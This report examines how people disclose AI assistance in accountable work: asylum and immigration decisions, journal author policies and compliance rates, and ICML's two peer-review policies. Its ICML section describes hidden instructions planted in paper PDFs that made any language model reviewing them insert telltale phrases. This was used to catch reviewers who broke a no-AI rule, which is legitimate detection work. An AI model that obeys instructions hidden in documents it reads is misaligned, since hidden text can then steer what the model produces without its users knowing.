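# Disclosing AI Assistance in Accountable Human Decisions: What Must Be Attributed, and in How Much Detail

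## What a disclosure rule can ask for, and what each level of detail shows

AI disclosure means declaring or recording that an artificial intelligence system contributed to work for which a person is accountable. The system is usually a chatbot or another tool built on a large language model, a program that writes text in response to instructions. The work may be a research paper, a court filing, a medical note, an audit or an official's decision. As these tools spread, journals, courts, regulators and legislatures have begun to write disclosure rules. Some require a single sentence naming the tool, some require the person to keep the chatbot's drafts, and many exempt slight help.

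An attribution rule governs what an accountable decision-maker discloses to an overseer about AI contributions. The decision-maker signs the document or decision and is responsible for it, whatever tools were used. The overseer checks the decision-maker's work, and may be an editor, an opposing party, an appeal court, a regulator or an inspector. An AI contribution is anything an AI system supplied on the way to the decision, including summaries, searches and advice as well as wording.

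### Why a signature may not satisfy an overseer

A signature establishes who is responsible for a decision, and for some purposes that is all an overseer needs. Canadian courts have leaned toward this view. In Haghshenas v Canada (2023), an applicant argued that officials had used AI to help refuse a work permit, through a program called Chinook that presents application data in a more convenient form. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* recounts that the judge rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. According to Law360 Canada, courts continue to uphold such processing where a human officer remains responsible. The immigration department maintains that Chinook does not use AI to make or recommend decisions, so the case was easier to decide than one about a chatbot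 would be.

A signature doesn't show how the signer reached the decision. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, argues that a person can keep formal responsibility for a judgment whose substance came largely from an AI system. Who wrote the text is a poor guide to where the judgment came from. One person may write every sentence after a chatbot has set the angle and the criteria, while another has a chatbot write most of the text to a plan they had already settled. Ye's test is whether the signer can explain the judgment, defend it and correct it if it goes wrong. This is a position paper and presents no measurements, but the distinction is useful because a signature doesn't show whether the signer could pass that test.

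A dispute in Britain is about this. The Home Office, the interior ministry, decides asylum claims, and since April 2026 its caseworkers have had AI summaries of applicants' interviews. The minister responsible, Norris (2026), stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that nobody can use the tool to decide a claim and that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that a human sign-off does not solve the problem, because the caseworker reads the tool's text before deciding. Johari (2026) adds that the tool reconstructs the applicant's account instead of retrieving it, and does not indicate where the reconstruction departs from the transcript. Both sides could be right. A caseworker who reads the summary and then all fifty pages of transcript has done what the minister requires, but may still have read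 them with the summary in mind.

### Errors and undue influence

Disclosure rules often treat two problems as one, though they need different remedies. The first is error, meaning a false statement in the document, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. An overseer can find an error by checking the document, without knowing whether AI was involved. Overseers sometimes miss errors that such a check could find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes invented references that got past a lawyer, a trial court and the peer reviewers of leading conferences.

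A Canadian immigration refusal shows how such an error comes to light. The letter rejected a biomedical researcher because her duties did not match the work experience she claimed, and it listed those duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done any of this or put it in her application, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. The letter included a notice that the department had used generative AI. According to the Toronto Star's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the notice also stated that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. The notice did not help reveal the mistake, which anyone who knew the applicant's job could have found.

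The other problem is undue influence, where an AI contribution changes the outcome without the person having assessed it independently. A doctor who reads an AI suggestion, checks it against the patient and changes her mind has used the tool well. If she changes her mind without checking, the influence is undue, even though every sentence in the resulting document may be true.

An overseer also can't rely on asking the signer, because people often don't notice that a tool has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and were largely sceptical of them, yet the summaries often influenced them even when they had marked them as unhelpful. Knowing that a text came from AI and distrusting it therefore seems to be weak protection against its influence. Research reviewed in *Reactive Writers*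 (2026) also found that writing assistants with a built-in opinion changed what people wrote and what they later thought, often without their noticing.

The official evidence on the asylum tool relies heavily on officials' own accounts. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports 11 interviews with officials who had used the tool's summaries in a pilot. No interviewee felt that a summary had influenced a decision or could do so. The evaluators also gathered better evidence by sampling decisions made with and without the tool, and found similar quality. But technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show what happens when a faulty summary reaches the person deciding. Researchers can measure influence by recording someone's own view before the AI's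 advice appears, but an ordinary case file contains no such baseline judgement.

Omissions deserve particular attention because a summary can mislead without stating anything untrue. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors wrote comments on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. They flagged missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. The tool ran on a 2023 model that could take in only a few notes at once, which explains some of the gaps, but the pattern is not limited to that tool. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

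### Four levels of detail

Attribution rules can require disclosure at four levels.

| Level | What the person supplies |
|---|---|
| Tool-level | The name of the system |
| Task-level | The jobs for which they used it |
| Passage-level | Marks on the text that it produced |
| Prompt-level | The instructions they gave and the answers they received |

Voluntary statements tend to stop at the second level of detail. The paper *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which presents a form that helps researchers write disclosures, ends with a statement made using that form. It says that ChatGPT 5.2 was used to improve the language, draft tables, write and debug analysis code, and provide "limited analytical inspiration". This is fuller than most such statements, but an overseer would most want more detail about the last item, because it concerns the paper's conclusions. A survey of computer scientists,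 *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), gave respondents a list of details that a disclosure might include. The list included the model's name, the task, the reason for using AI and the degree of human oversight, but not marked passages or prompts.

Passage-level marking is less exact than it sounds. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) points out that a label of "human" or "AI" cannot show how proofreading, revising and rewriting successively shaped a paragraph. It also cites evidence that people later misremember which ideas and text were their own, most of all when they and the AI worked on a text together. Someone marking passages from memory a week later will get some of them wrong in good faith. The paper proposes software that links each request to the words it changed, which combines passage-level and prompt-level disclosure.

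### Exemptions and access

A rule at any level of detail must also specify which uses are exempt. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) summarises a scheme by Resnik and Hosseini that classifies disclosure as mandatory, optional or unnecessary, depending on whether the use was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work. A cruder but more common approach exempts help with form but not with content, so a writer need not disclose that AI corrected the grammar but must disclose that it supplied an argument.

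That line is less reliable than it looks. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judge the writers without knowing which paragraphs had AI help. The writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged when they used AI. Many writers objected to these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text. Tone matters a great deal in political opinion, so the effect could be much smaller in, say, an audit memo.

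Some rules instead use an influence test, which requires disclosure when AI generated or influenced the substance of a document, but not when someone merely opened a chatbot. This is the right thing to test for, but the signer usually applies the test to herself, and the people in *First Impressions* could have honestly answered "no".

A rule must also set who gets to see the information. It may require the person or institution to publish it, hand it over on request, or only keep drafts, logs or working papers on file for an overseer. British government bodies have done the first two. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children, published a record in the government's register of algorithms. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) draws on that record to report that the service's caseworkers now receive an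 AI summary with each barring referral. The record describes the system in general, and nobody has published how often the summaries are right. The Home Office released some results of its checks on the asylum tool in answer to freedom of information requests but refused to release the prompt, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group. The Home Office does not tell applicants that AI has summarised their interviews.

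Disclosures that more people can see tend to contain less detail. A published notice has to be short and must not expose anyone's medical history, whereas a record kept on file can include everything. Ye warns that detailed records of how people work can also be used to monitor them, which gives them a reason to switch to private tools that leave no log.

### One benefit claim at each level

Suppose an official has to decide a claim for disability benefit. The file is long, so she asks a chatbot to summarise it. The summary is fluent and every sentence is accurate, but it leaves out a hospital specialist's letter describing how little the claimant can do unaided. Relying on the summary, the official concludes that the evidence does not establish a need for help, and refuses the claim. She types the reasons herself. The chatbot then polishes the refusal letter at her request, without changing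 the meaning of her reasons, and she signs it.

Under a tool-level rule, the letter includes a line saying that the official used a chatbot. The line would be equally true of a colleague who read the whole file and asked the chatbot only for help with commas, so the claimant's adviser cannot tell the two cases apart. If every letter from the office includes the line, it also gives the adviser no reason to pick out this claim for a second look.

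In a task-level disclosure, the official states that the chatbot summarised the file and polished the letter. This gives an overseer something to investigate, because the summary came before the decision and bore on the evidence. The disclosure still doesn't reveal the specialist's letter, but a tribunal can now ask to see the summary and ask the official whether she also read the documents. That is a considerable gain for one extra line of text. It depends on her thinking of the summary as something to declare. If she regards it as a reading aid, or if the rule covers only text that ends up in the letter, she will mention only the polishing.

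Passage-level disclosure does worse than task-level disclosure in this case, although it requires more work. The official marks the sentences that the chatbot reworded, but she has nothing to mark for the summary because none of its sentences appear in the letter. An overseer who follows the marks will examine harmless changes of phrasing and assume that the underlying reasons are the official's own. In a sense they are, because she formed and typed them herself, but she relied on incomplete evidence.

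With prompt-level disclosure, the overseer receives the request for a summary, the summary itself and the exchange about the letter. The overseer can then detect the omission, but only if someone compares the summary with the file, because the summary looks complete on its own. Fox and colleagues note that an omission "leaves no text to point at", and they measured how this affects automated checkers. They built pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with a single planted flaw, and had AI models compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. When the flaw was added or altered content, the checkers scored the flawed note below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. The checkers did better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but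 the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones.

Human checkers may do better. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught missing and invented information at about the same rate, although Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect. The summaries reportedly saved 23 minutes a case in the asylum pilot, but an overseer who compares every summary with its transcript loses much of that time.

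Checkers also have to count an omission as a failure. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from the department's own disclosures that Home Office specialists reviewed 203 asylum summaries after the national rollout and failed 45. Their marking form has a criterion for whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that criterion alone. Under this form, the official's summary in the benefit case might have passed.

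The claimant can check the summary most easily, because she sent in the specialist's letter and knows it exists. If she were given the summary, she could see within minutes that the letter is missing from it. One page sent on request would help her more than a complete log that nobody opens. The omission would not quite prove undue influence, since the official might have read the letter separately and given it little weight. An overseer would need a note of which documents the official opened, or of what the official thought before seeing the summary, to settle that.

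Five questions separate a rule that could have helped this claimant from one that could not, and they apply as well to journals, courts, hospitals and audit firms:

1. What triggers the duty: any use of AI, use for particular tasks, or influence on the substance?
2. At which of the four levels must the person disclose?
3. Who sees the result, and do they have to ask for it?
4. Does anyone check it against something else, such as the source documents or the tool's own log?
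5. If the person complied fully and honestly, could an overseer detect undue influence from what they disclosed?

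## Journal authors: declarations that are required and seldom made

Scientific journals began writing disclosure rules in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and several research teams have since counted how many authors follow them. Most of the rules bar AI systems from being listed as authors and require human authors to declare using them. The rules vary more on which kinds of help an author may leave undeclared and how much detail a declaration needs.

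### What journals require

Many medical journals base their rules on the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*. Authors may not list an AI system as an author, and must disclose their use of AI at tool and task level, stating which tool they used and for what purpose. The publisher Longwoods adapted ICMJE's wording for its own policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, which requires authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper.

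BMJ's *AI use*, the policy of the company that publishes the *British Medical Journal*, goes further. Authors must name the technology and state why they used it and what task it performed. They put this in the contributor section, and add a fuller description to the methods section if they used AI in the research itself. BMJ also suggests that they send the editor a summary of their inputs, the system's outputs and how they reviewed those outputs. The account of their review bears most directly on undue influence, but it is optional. Authors must also disclose AI use in the key sources they cite, "to the best of the authors' knowledge", though in most cases they won't know much about it.

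A few journals ask for prompts. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, requires authors who generated research results with a chatbot to supply the full prompt, the date and time of the query, and the tool's version. *Science* also requires the exact prompt and version, according to Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship*, an unsigned fact sheet. Prompt-level disclosure should also include the chatbot's answer, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time, and an editor with only the prompt can't recover what the authors saw.

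Publishers disagree most about help with language. Nature Portfolio lets authors use AI for copy-editing without declaring it, according to the same fact sheet. BMJ's policy has no such exemption, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include a grammar checker built on machine learning. An author may therefore have to declare AI copy-editing to BMJ but not to Nature Portfolio. Matsubara (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals' own policies require a declaration when AI helps to revise or edit a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling, and that authors can't easily tell which of these they have done.

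The line between writing and content is also unclear. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 100 journals, of which 84 mentioned AI in their guidelines and 79 required disclosure. Sixty-four allowed AI in manuscript writing and 38 prohibited it for content generation, so at least 18 of the 84 did both. Authors submitting to those journals have to decide for themselves which uses count as writing and which count as content generation.

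### The gap between use and declaration

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined 5,114 leading journals and more than 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. Of those, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure.

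He and Bu estimated authors' use of AI by counting adjectives in abstracts. Chatbots use some adjectives more than human writers do, so a rise in those words across thousands of abstracts suggests AI-assisted text. Suppose an adjective makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 10 in every 1,000 in AI-written ones. If it makes up 2.8 in every 1,000 in this month's abstracts, the estimate is that one-fifth of the text is AI-written. The method considers all adjectives together and finds the AI share that makes the observed frequencies most likely. He and Bu checked the results with three other methods, including a list of 110 telltale words and a commercial detector. All showed similar trends, though the detector agreed less closely.

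By this measure, AI use rose steeply from 2023, and about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. This reflects less badly on the policies than the paper's title suggests, because almost all of them permit AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. He and Bu accept that reducing it may not be the policies' real purpose. The comparison is also less clear because they did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers they counted as coming from journals with a policy must have appeared before the policy did.

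He and Bu examined 75,172 full texts published since 2023 and found that authors disclosed AI help with writing in 76 of them, or 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers from that quarter showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the papers with disclosures were in journals with an AI policy, and roughly two-thirds of journals have such a policy. If those journals also published about two-thirds of all the papers, having a policy did little to make authors disclose.

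The count of 76 probably understates compliance, because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgements, and a few journals collect declarations in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see them. The ratio also does not mean that 39 authors in every 40 broke a rule, because the estimate describes a group of papers and cannot identify which of them had AI help, or separate polishing, which some journals exempt, from drafting. The estimate also misses any help that leaves no trace in the wording, as when an author asks a chatbot what her results mean and writes up the answer in her own words.

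Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) bases its figure on papers published in December and archived in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The figure is much higher than earlier estimates. If it is right, an editor can learn very little about a particular manuscript from word patterns associated with AI, since nearly every manuscript will have them.

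### Asking on the submission form

Authors seem to declare AI use more often when they have to answer a question about it. Since April 2024, BMJ has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use when they submit a paper. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 of its journals. The JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has asked authors similar questions since 2023. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports a disclosure rate of 3.3% for the network, though Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that declarations more than doubled over the period they studied.

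BMJ's rate is about 13 times the one He and Bu found for early 2025. The comparison is rough, because the BMJ figure covers any kind of AI use in submitted manuscripts, while the other covers help with writing in published papers. But a compulsory question has clear advantages over a policy page. An author can overlook a policy page, or decide that it doesn't apply to her, and so disclose nothing. She has to answer a compulsory question while she can still remember what she did, and she can conceal it only by giving a false answer. Her answer also goes first to an editor, which may feel safer than disclosing it in a paper that her colleagues will read. To measure how much each of these differences matters, a publisher would have to assign authors at random to one arrangement or the other.

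Even so, 5.7% is low compared with earlier surveys, in which between 28% and 76% of researchers reported using AI in their work. Part of the gap arises because the surveys covered any use of AI, while BMJ's form covers only one manuscript. AlFayyad and colleagues nevertheless suspect under-reporting. Editors also have nothing to check a "no" against.

The declarations that BMJ did receive were mostly about the least consequential uses. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, the team's conference abstract, reports that 87% of the 1,431 manuscripts with a declaration used AI to improve the writing. Nature Portfolio's exemption might have covered much of that use. Only 87 manuscripts used AI to generate data or other output, 49 to search the literature and 44 to collect or analyse data. Awesome Capital reports that 31.4% of the declarations did not name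 the tool, although the name is the first thing BMJ's policy requires.

### Tick-boxes or fuller accounts

*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 journals over the first seven months of 2025 and reports statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles, or 2.5%. *Academic Medicine* provided guidance for authors, yet only two of its 135 empirical articles included a statement. The statements averaged 43 words. Typically the authors named the tool, accepted responsibility for the text and described the use in a word or two, most often "editing" or "translation". Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure and suspect that it is more performative than informative. Forty-two of the 51 articles came from countries where English is not the native language, so most authors who disclosed had an easily understood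 reason for wanting help.

Editors may be getting roughly what they ask for. In interviews reported in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, most editors of health education journals wanted disclosures to include the tool, the task and a statement of responsibility, and complained that authors often omitted or misplaced even these. One editor praised a statement in which the author said that AI had suggested paraphrases and ideas for structuring the introduction and conclusion, and that she had not used all of them. That is unusually candid, but readers still can't tell which ideas she used.

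One remedy is to ask for less prose. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that authors disclose AI by function, such as literature retrieval, proof repair or drafting, and normally leave out the product's name. A journal could turn such a list into tick-boxes on the submission form. The boxes would take seconds to tick and would settle much of the uncertainty about which uses count, because an author who sees a box for literature searches knows that she has to declare one. A box for "suggested an interpretation of the results" might bring out the use that word counts miss and few authors volunteer. A tick can't show where in the paper the AI contributed, or whether anybody checked what it supplied.

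Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues for much fuller accounts, which he wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require and researchers to treat as part of the research rather than an extra chore. His own statement reports that he used a chatbot to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents on reasoning under uncertainty, remind him of words and help with the bibliography. The examples and precedents bear on his argument, so a sceptical reader knows to ask whether the chatbot selected them fairly. The declaration by He and Bu is more detailed still. They list their models and the tasks each performed, and supply the prompts they used to classify journal policies, so another team could repeat that step.

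De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, suggests a more useful kind of disclosure, in which authors specify which section, theorem or lemma AI helped with and whether it explored ideas, proved something or reviewed a proof. This ties the AI contribution to a claim instead of a sentence. The equivalent in a medical paper would be to name the table, analysis or conclusion. An author would then have to declare a conclusion that a chatbot suggested, even if she typed it herself.

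Journals could combine the two approaches by having every author tick boxes and requiring an explanation only from those who tick one that bears on the findings. Those authors would say which claims the AI use affected and how they checked them. Most of the authors in the BMJ study would have finished in under a minute. Most journals now offer a blank space for free text, which has mainly produced 43-word statements about editing.

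### Why mathematicians declare more

Mathematicians now declare AI use far more often than these medical authors did. In *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Abrishami (2026) found acknowledgements in 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in April 2026. By August the share was 25%, and 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution. De Bie then read all 152 new preprints in two fields from one week of September and found that 61 disclosed AI use, 53 of them for the mathematics itself. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

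| Papers | Where authors declared AI use | Share declaring it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers, first quarter of 2025 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.43% | He and Bu |
| Medical education articles, January to July 2025 | In the article | 2.5% | Ans and colleagues |
| BMJ submissions, April to November 2024 | On submission, in answer to a compulsory question | 5.7% | AlFayyad and colleagues |
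| Mathematics preprints, April 2026 | In the preprint | 4% | Abrishami |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | In the preprint | 25% | Abrishami |
| Preprints in two fields of mathematics, September 2026 | In the preprint | 40% | De Bie |

Dates explain some of the contrast, since the medical figures are from 2024 and 2025. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge the use of a large language model. A new count at BMJ might also be much higher.

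Mathematicians are probably not just more candid than doctors, since in April they were declaring AI less often than BMJ's authors had in 2024. The change over the following months was largely in what AI could do for them. As the systems began to prove publishable results, more authors had AI help to declare, and that help contributed to the mathematics itself. An author who doesn't mention that AI proved her main lemma takes credit for a proof she did not find, which is more serious than leaving out a grammar check. Mathematicians also expect an author to understand the argument, verify it and answer for it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out this norm.

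Mathematicians may also risk less by admitting to AI use. Guo would judge correctness by the same standard with or without AI, and a referee can check a proof line by line whoever found it. Readers of a clinical paper can't check the authors' judgement that way, so they have more reason to trust the paper less if it discloses AI use. If this explanation is right, mathematicians' openness about AI won't spread easily to fields where people have to take an expert's judgement partly on trust.

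Colleagues have also encouraged disclosure. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, has thousands of signatories and emphasises transparency and proper attribution, according to Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever*. For every paper in his sample, De Bie emailed the authors to ask them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had received 33 replies when he wrote up the results, and several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision.

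A missing AI statement is ambiguous even in mathematics. Of De Bie's 152 papers, 85 had no statement, and only six included a statement that the authors had used no AI. He recommends that authors who used none say so, because otherwise readers can't distinguish them from authors who forgot or preferred not to say. Springer has told the editors of a journal on whose board he serves that it will start requiring an AI statement with every new paper by the end of 2026.

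### Credit for AI and for companies

Because AI now supplies proofs, mathematicians also disagree about who should appear as the author. The paper that settled a well-known problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points lists only "OpenAI" as its author. After the blog Computational Complexity named the staff who had prompted the system and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result (*Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). The blogger agreed in this case but expected harder cases. Anthropic, by contrast, lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta.

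Most publishers would not accept Claude as an author. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for editors, which excludes AI tools because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Pennock's *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) extends the argument to systems that carry out research on their own, and adds that scientists who use them must accurately disclose what the systems contributed. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that some mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration, which insists on human authors, because they think a system that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. The blog defends the declaration's insistence as a political position, not as something that follows from the concept of an author. A Stanford conference, by contrast, has required its contributors to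 list an AI as first author.

An overseer gains little from seeing a company or a model credited as an author. A company can accept responsibility for a proof, but its name doesn't identify anyone who could explain and defend the argument, as Ye's test requires. Listing "Claude" as an author shows that the model contributed something, but not whether it found the central idea or tidied up a lemma. A statement of the kind De Bie recommends could give the model full credit for each theorem it proved, while the author list named only the people who answer for the paper.

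## Peer reviewers: AI use under rules that were checked

Journal editors can do little to check an author's statement that she used no AI, but some computer science conferences have checked AI use by their peer reviewers, the experts who assess papers before publication. These conferences publish full papers and are as important in the field as journals. Typically, three or four reviewers each score a paper and write a report on it. An area chair, who does an editor's job for a batch of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

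A chatbot's opinion can therefore reach the decision through a reviewer without the area chair knowing. The area chair needs to know whether each assessment is the reviewer's own and whether the assessments are independent. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with the human reviewers' scores. If two of a paper's three reviewers took their verdicts from chatbots, the area chair may think two experts agree when their reviews are closer to one opinion counted twice.

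### Two policies at ICML

The best evidence on reviewers comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. The conference had banned reviewers from using large language models the year before. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). The organisers decided to run both policies at once.

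Policy A prohibited using language models, except incidentally through tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B, as ICML set it out, let reviewers ask a model to explain concepts, find related work and polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B.

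Policy B sensibly allows help with understanding or wording but not with the verdict. Its suggested workflow has the reviewer write down her overall judgement and main reasons outside the chatbot before returning to it for polishing. Those notes would come close to a baseline judgement, but ICML did not ask reviewers to submit them. ICML also did not tell area chairs which policy each reviewer was following, so they could not know whether a review that looked AI-written broke a rule.

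### Hidden phrases and rejected papers

To check compliance with Policy A, the organisers put an instruction invisible to human readers in each paper's PDF. It told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. Every flagged review was then examined by hand. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

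They found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who review other people's papers in return for having their own reviewed. ICML rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions. It deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of each one's reviews contained the phrases.

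The penalty also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Co-authors lost their papers along with the reviewer, and some area chairs had to find replacement reviewers. The organisers acknowledge that the method was easy to evade, that reviewers could read about it for almost the whole review period, and that it may have caught only the most careless violators. In a survey after the conference, several reviewers and area chairs called the method "already obsolete", and some argued that unenforceable restrictions mainly punish honest reviewers. These are good reasons to doubt that the method will work again, but not to doubt the 795 findings.

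ICML said only that those reviewers had used a model at some point, and did not judge their intentions or the quality of their reviews. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 51 repeat offenders had probably outsourced the thinking as well as the writing. That is plausible, but a reviewer who reached her own verdict and then gave a chatbot her notes and the PDF could have produced the same phrases.

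### Why the phrases are better evidence than a survey

A survey can show that people used AI, but it is weaker evidence that they knowingly broke a rule. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously, and 22.5% of those who said they were under Policy A admitted using a language model. Some may have misremembered their policy, since almost 10% of respondents weren't sure which one applied to them. Others may have counted their use of a grammar checker that the policy allowed.

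The reviewers ICML caught had accepted the ban in advance and had seen a reminder of it on every paper assigned to them. Their reviews contained two phrases that almost certainly came from a model, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to confess. A few reviewers may have forgotten the rule despite the reminders, but it is hard to believe that most did.

The survey is better evidence of how common the breaches were. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, which gave an even higher figure.

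| Measure | Policy A: no AI | Policy B: limited AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 52% | 65% |

The 506 reviewers were between 4% and 5% of those under Policy A. If the survey respondents were typical, the hidden phrases caught fewer than one in five of the reviewers who broke the ban. The true share caught may be lower, because the conference's highest-rated reviewers were overrepresented in the survey.

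### What an AI-text detector can establish

Detectors such as Pangram look for patterns in the writing and need no hidden instruction. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose more predictable words than people do, so a more predictable text is more likely to have been written by a chatbot. The makers of Pangram and its competitor GPTZero instead trained classifiers on large numbers of human texts and AI-written counterparts.

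Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The human reviews dated from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped write them, and the team used AI models to generate or polish the rest. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero caught 95.8% and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones.

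Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews, 20% of them AI-written, and uses a detector about as good as GPTZero was in that test. If the detector catches 95% of the 2,000 AI-written reviews, it flags 1,900 and misses 100. If it also flags 1% of the 8,000 human-written reviews, it wrongly flags 80. About 96% of its flags are then correct, but that share depends on how common AI-written reviews are. If only 5% were AI-written, the same detector would flag 475 reviews correctly and 95 wrongly, so one flag in six would be wrong.

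False accusations become more common when reviewers use AI to polish their own text. Pangram and GPTZero classed just over 3% of AI-polished human reviews as fully AI-generated. If half of the 8,000 human reviewers in the example had polished their text, and the detector flagged 3% of those reviews, the number of false accusations would double to 160. Under a rule like Policy B, many of the accused reviewers would have done only what the rule allowed. Under a total ban, flagging a polished review would not be a false accusation, because polishing breaks the rule too. But in the harder part of the test, Pangram classed about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human-written, so it would miss those violations.

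Detectors are safer for estimating how much AI text a field produces than for accusing a particular person. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) screened submissions to ten of its journals. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the detector flagged 23% of abstracts and 4.8% of reviewers' comments in 2024. It had flagged only 0.03% of comments from before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms explain very little of the rise. In late 2023, the journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. Detections in reviewers' comments fell for a quarter and then started rising again. Authors could use AI if they disclosed it, but fewer than 25% disclosed it, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

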